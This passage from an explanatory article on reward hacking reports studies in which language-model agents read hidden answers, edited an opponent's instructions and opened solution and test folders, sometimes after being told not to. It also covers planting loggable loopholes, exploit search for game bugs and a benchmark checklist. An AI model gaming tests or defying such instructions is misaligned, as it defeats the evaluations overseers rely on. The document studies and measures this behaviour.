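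| File that changes the opponent's instructions | 8 | 3.8% | 0%, 31.4% |

A model's rate of exploiting one loophole poorly predicted its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs but the highest rate of changing the opponent's instructions. Small differences in these rates mean little because there were only 25 sessions, five for each of five games, and one session changes the bug rate by four percentage points.

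In further tests, models usually hacked more as the puzzles became harder, and instructions not to hack reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that read the answer once nearly always read it again. This repetition is the best evidence that the behaviour is deliberate. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file once just out of curiosity, and a weak player might break the rules of Tower of Hanoi by mistake.

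They also report how often each model wins the games in which it didn't hack. This figure may overstate the skill of the models that hack most. Models hack more when a puzzle is hard, so the remaining games are probably easier than average.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 programming and computer administration tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could open. Without a warning, five agents opened these files in 23% to 48% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions cut the rate by nearly half or more for four agents but raised it from 48% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model still opened the files in 16% of runs when explicitly told not to read the folder.

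These rates are lower bounds because the software detects only the planted loopholes. They also depend heavily on which loopholes the designer plants. On another test, where the requirements contradict each other and a model can pass only by cheating, four of the same models cheated in 78% to 100% of cases. On a third test, they cheated in at most 2% of cases.

Researchers who plant a loophole must also tell hacks from honest failures. For one set of programming problems, *SimHack* (2026) counts a program as a hack only if it passes every example shown in the prompt and none of the additional tests. A program that passes some of the additional tests goes into a separate category, because it may be an honest but incomplete solution. This strict rule avoids labeling honest attempts as hacks, but it misses any hack that happens to pass one additional test.

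The same approach would suit Atari. HackAtari can already change a game's memory, so an experimenter could add a spot that gives points for standing still and log each visit. Comparing evolution strategies with gradient-based learning would then take far fewer runs. If agents found the planted loophole in about half of all runs, five runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one such discovery. Similar confidence with the Q\*bert bug might take 17 runs.

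### Letting the search test the game

Exploits are useful to game developers. Canonical ES found its Q\*bert bug 35 years after the game went on sale, and Toromanoff and colleagues found the BattleZone hang and several counter faults by accident. A studio could run the same kind of search on an unfinished game and fix the bugs it finds before release. The Go-Explore paper calls such discoveries commercially valuable for this reason.

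The best settings for finding bugs differ from those for a fair benchmark. Sticky actions disrupt exploits that need exact timing, so a tester would switch them off. A repeatable game also lets the developer replay the moves that led to a fault, much as a player reproduced the Q\*bert glitch on a real console by copying the recording. A search for high scores tends to settle on the first good exploit, so the tester has to fix or block it and run the search again. Rewarding new behaviour, as novelty search does, should help find faults that earn no points, such as a place where the player gets stuck.

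Software can flag suspicious episodes. Obvious signs include points that accumulate without progress through the levels, a huge negative reward, or a game that continues without giving any reward. A person still has to decide whether the agent has found a bug or a clever strategy. The crouching punch in Kung Fu Master would be flagged just as a broken enemy would, and only the designer can say whether the punch should stay in the game.

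### A checklist for reading and running a benchmark

- Report scores at two or more episode lengths, and investigate any game where the score grows in proportion to the time allowed.
- Log rewards below −1,000 and long stretches without reward, which may come from a faulty counter or a hung emulator.
- Print the score of every run in every game next to the median or interquartile mean.
- Count levels completed, or whatever else the intended task requires, and keep that count out of the training reward.
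- Watch the highest-scoring episode of each run as well as a typical one.
- Try several altered versions that people find no harder, including one that removes the easiest source of points.
- Plant a loophole that software can log, and treat the number of uses as a minimum.
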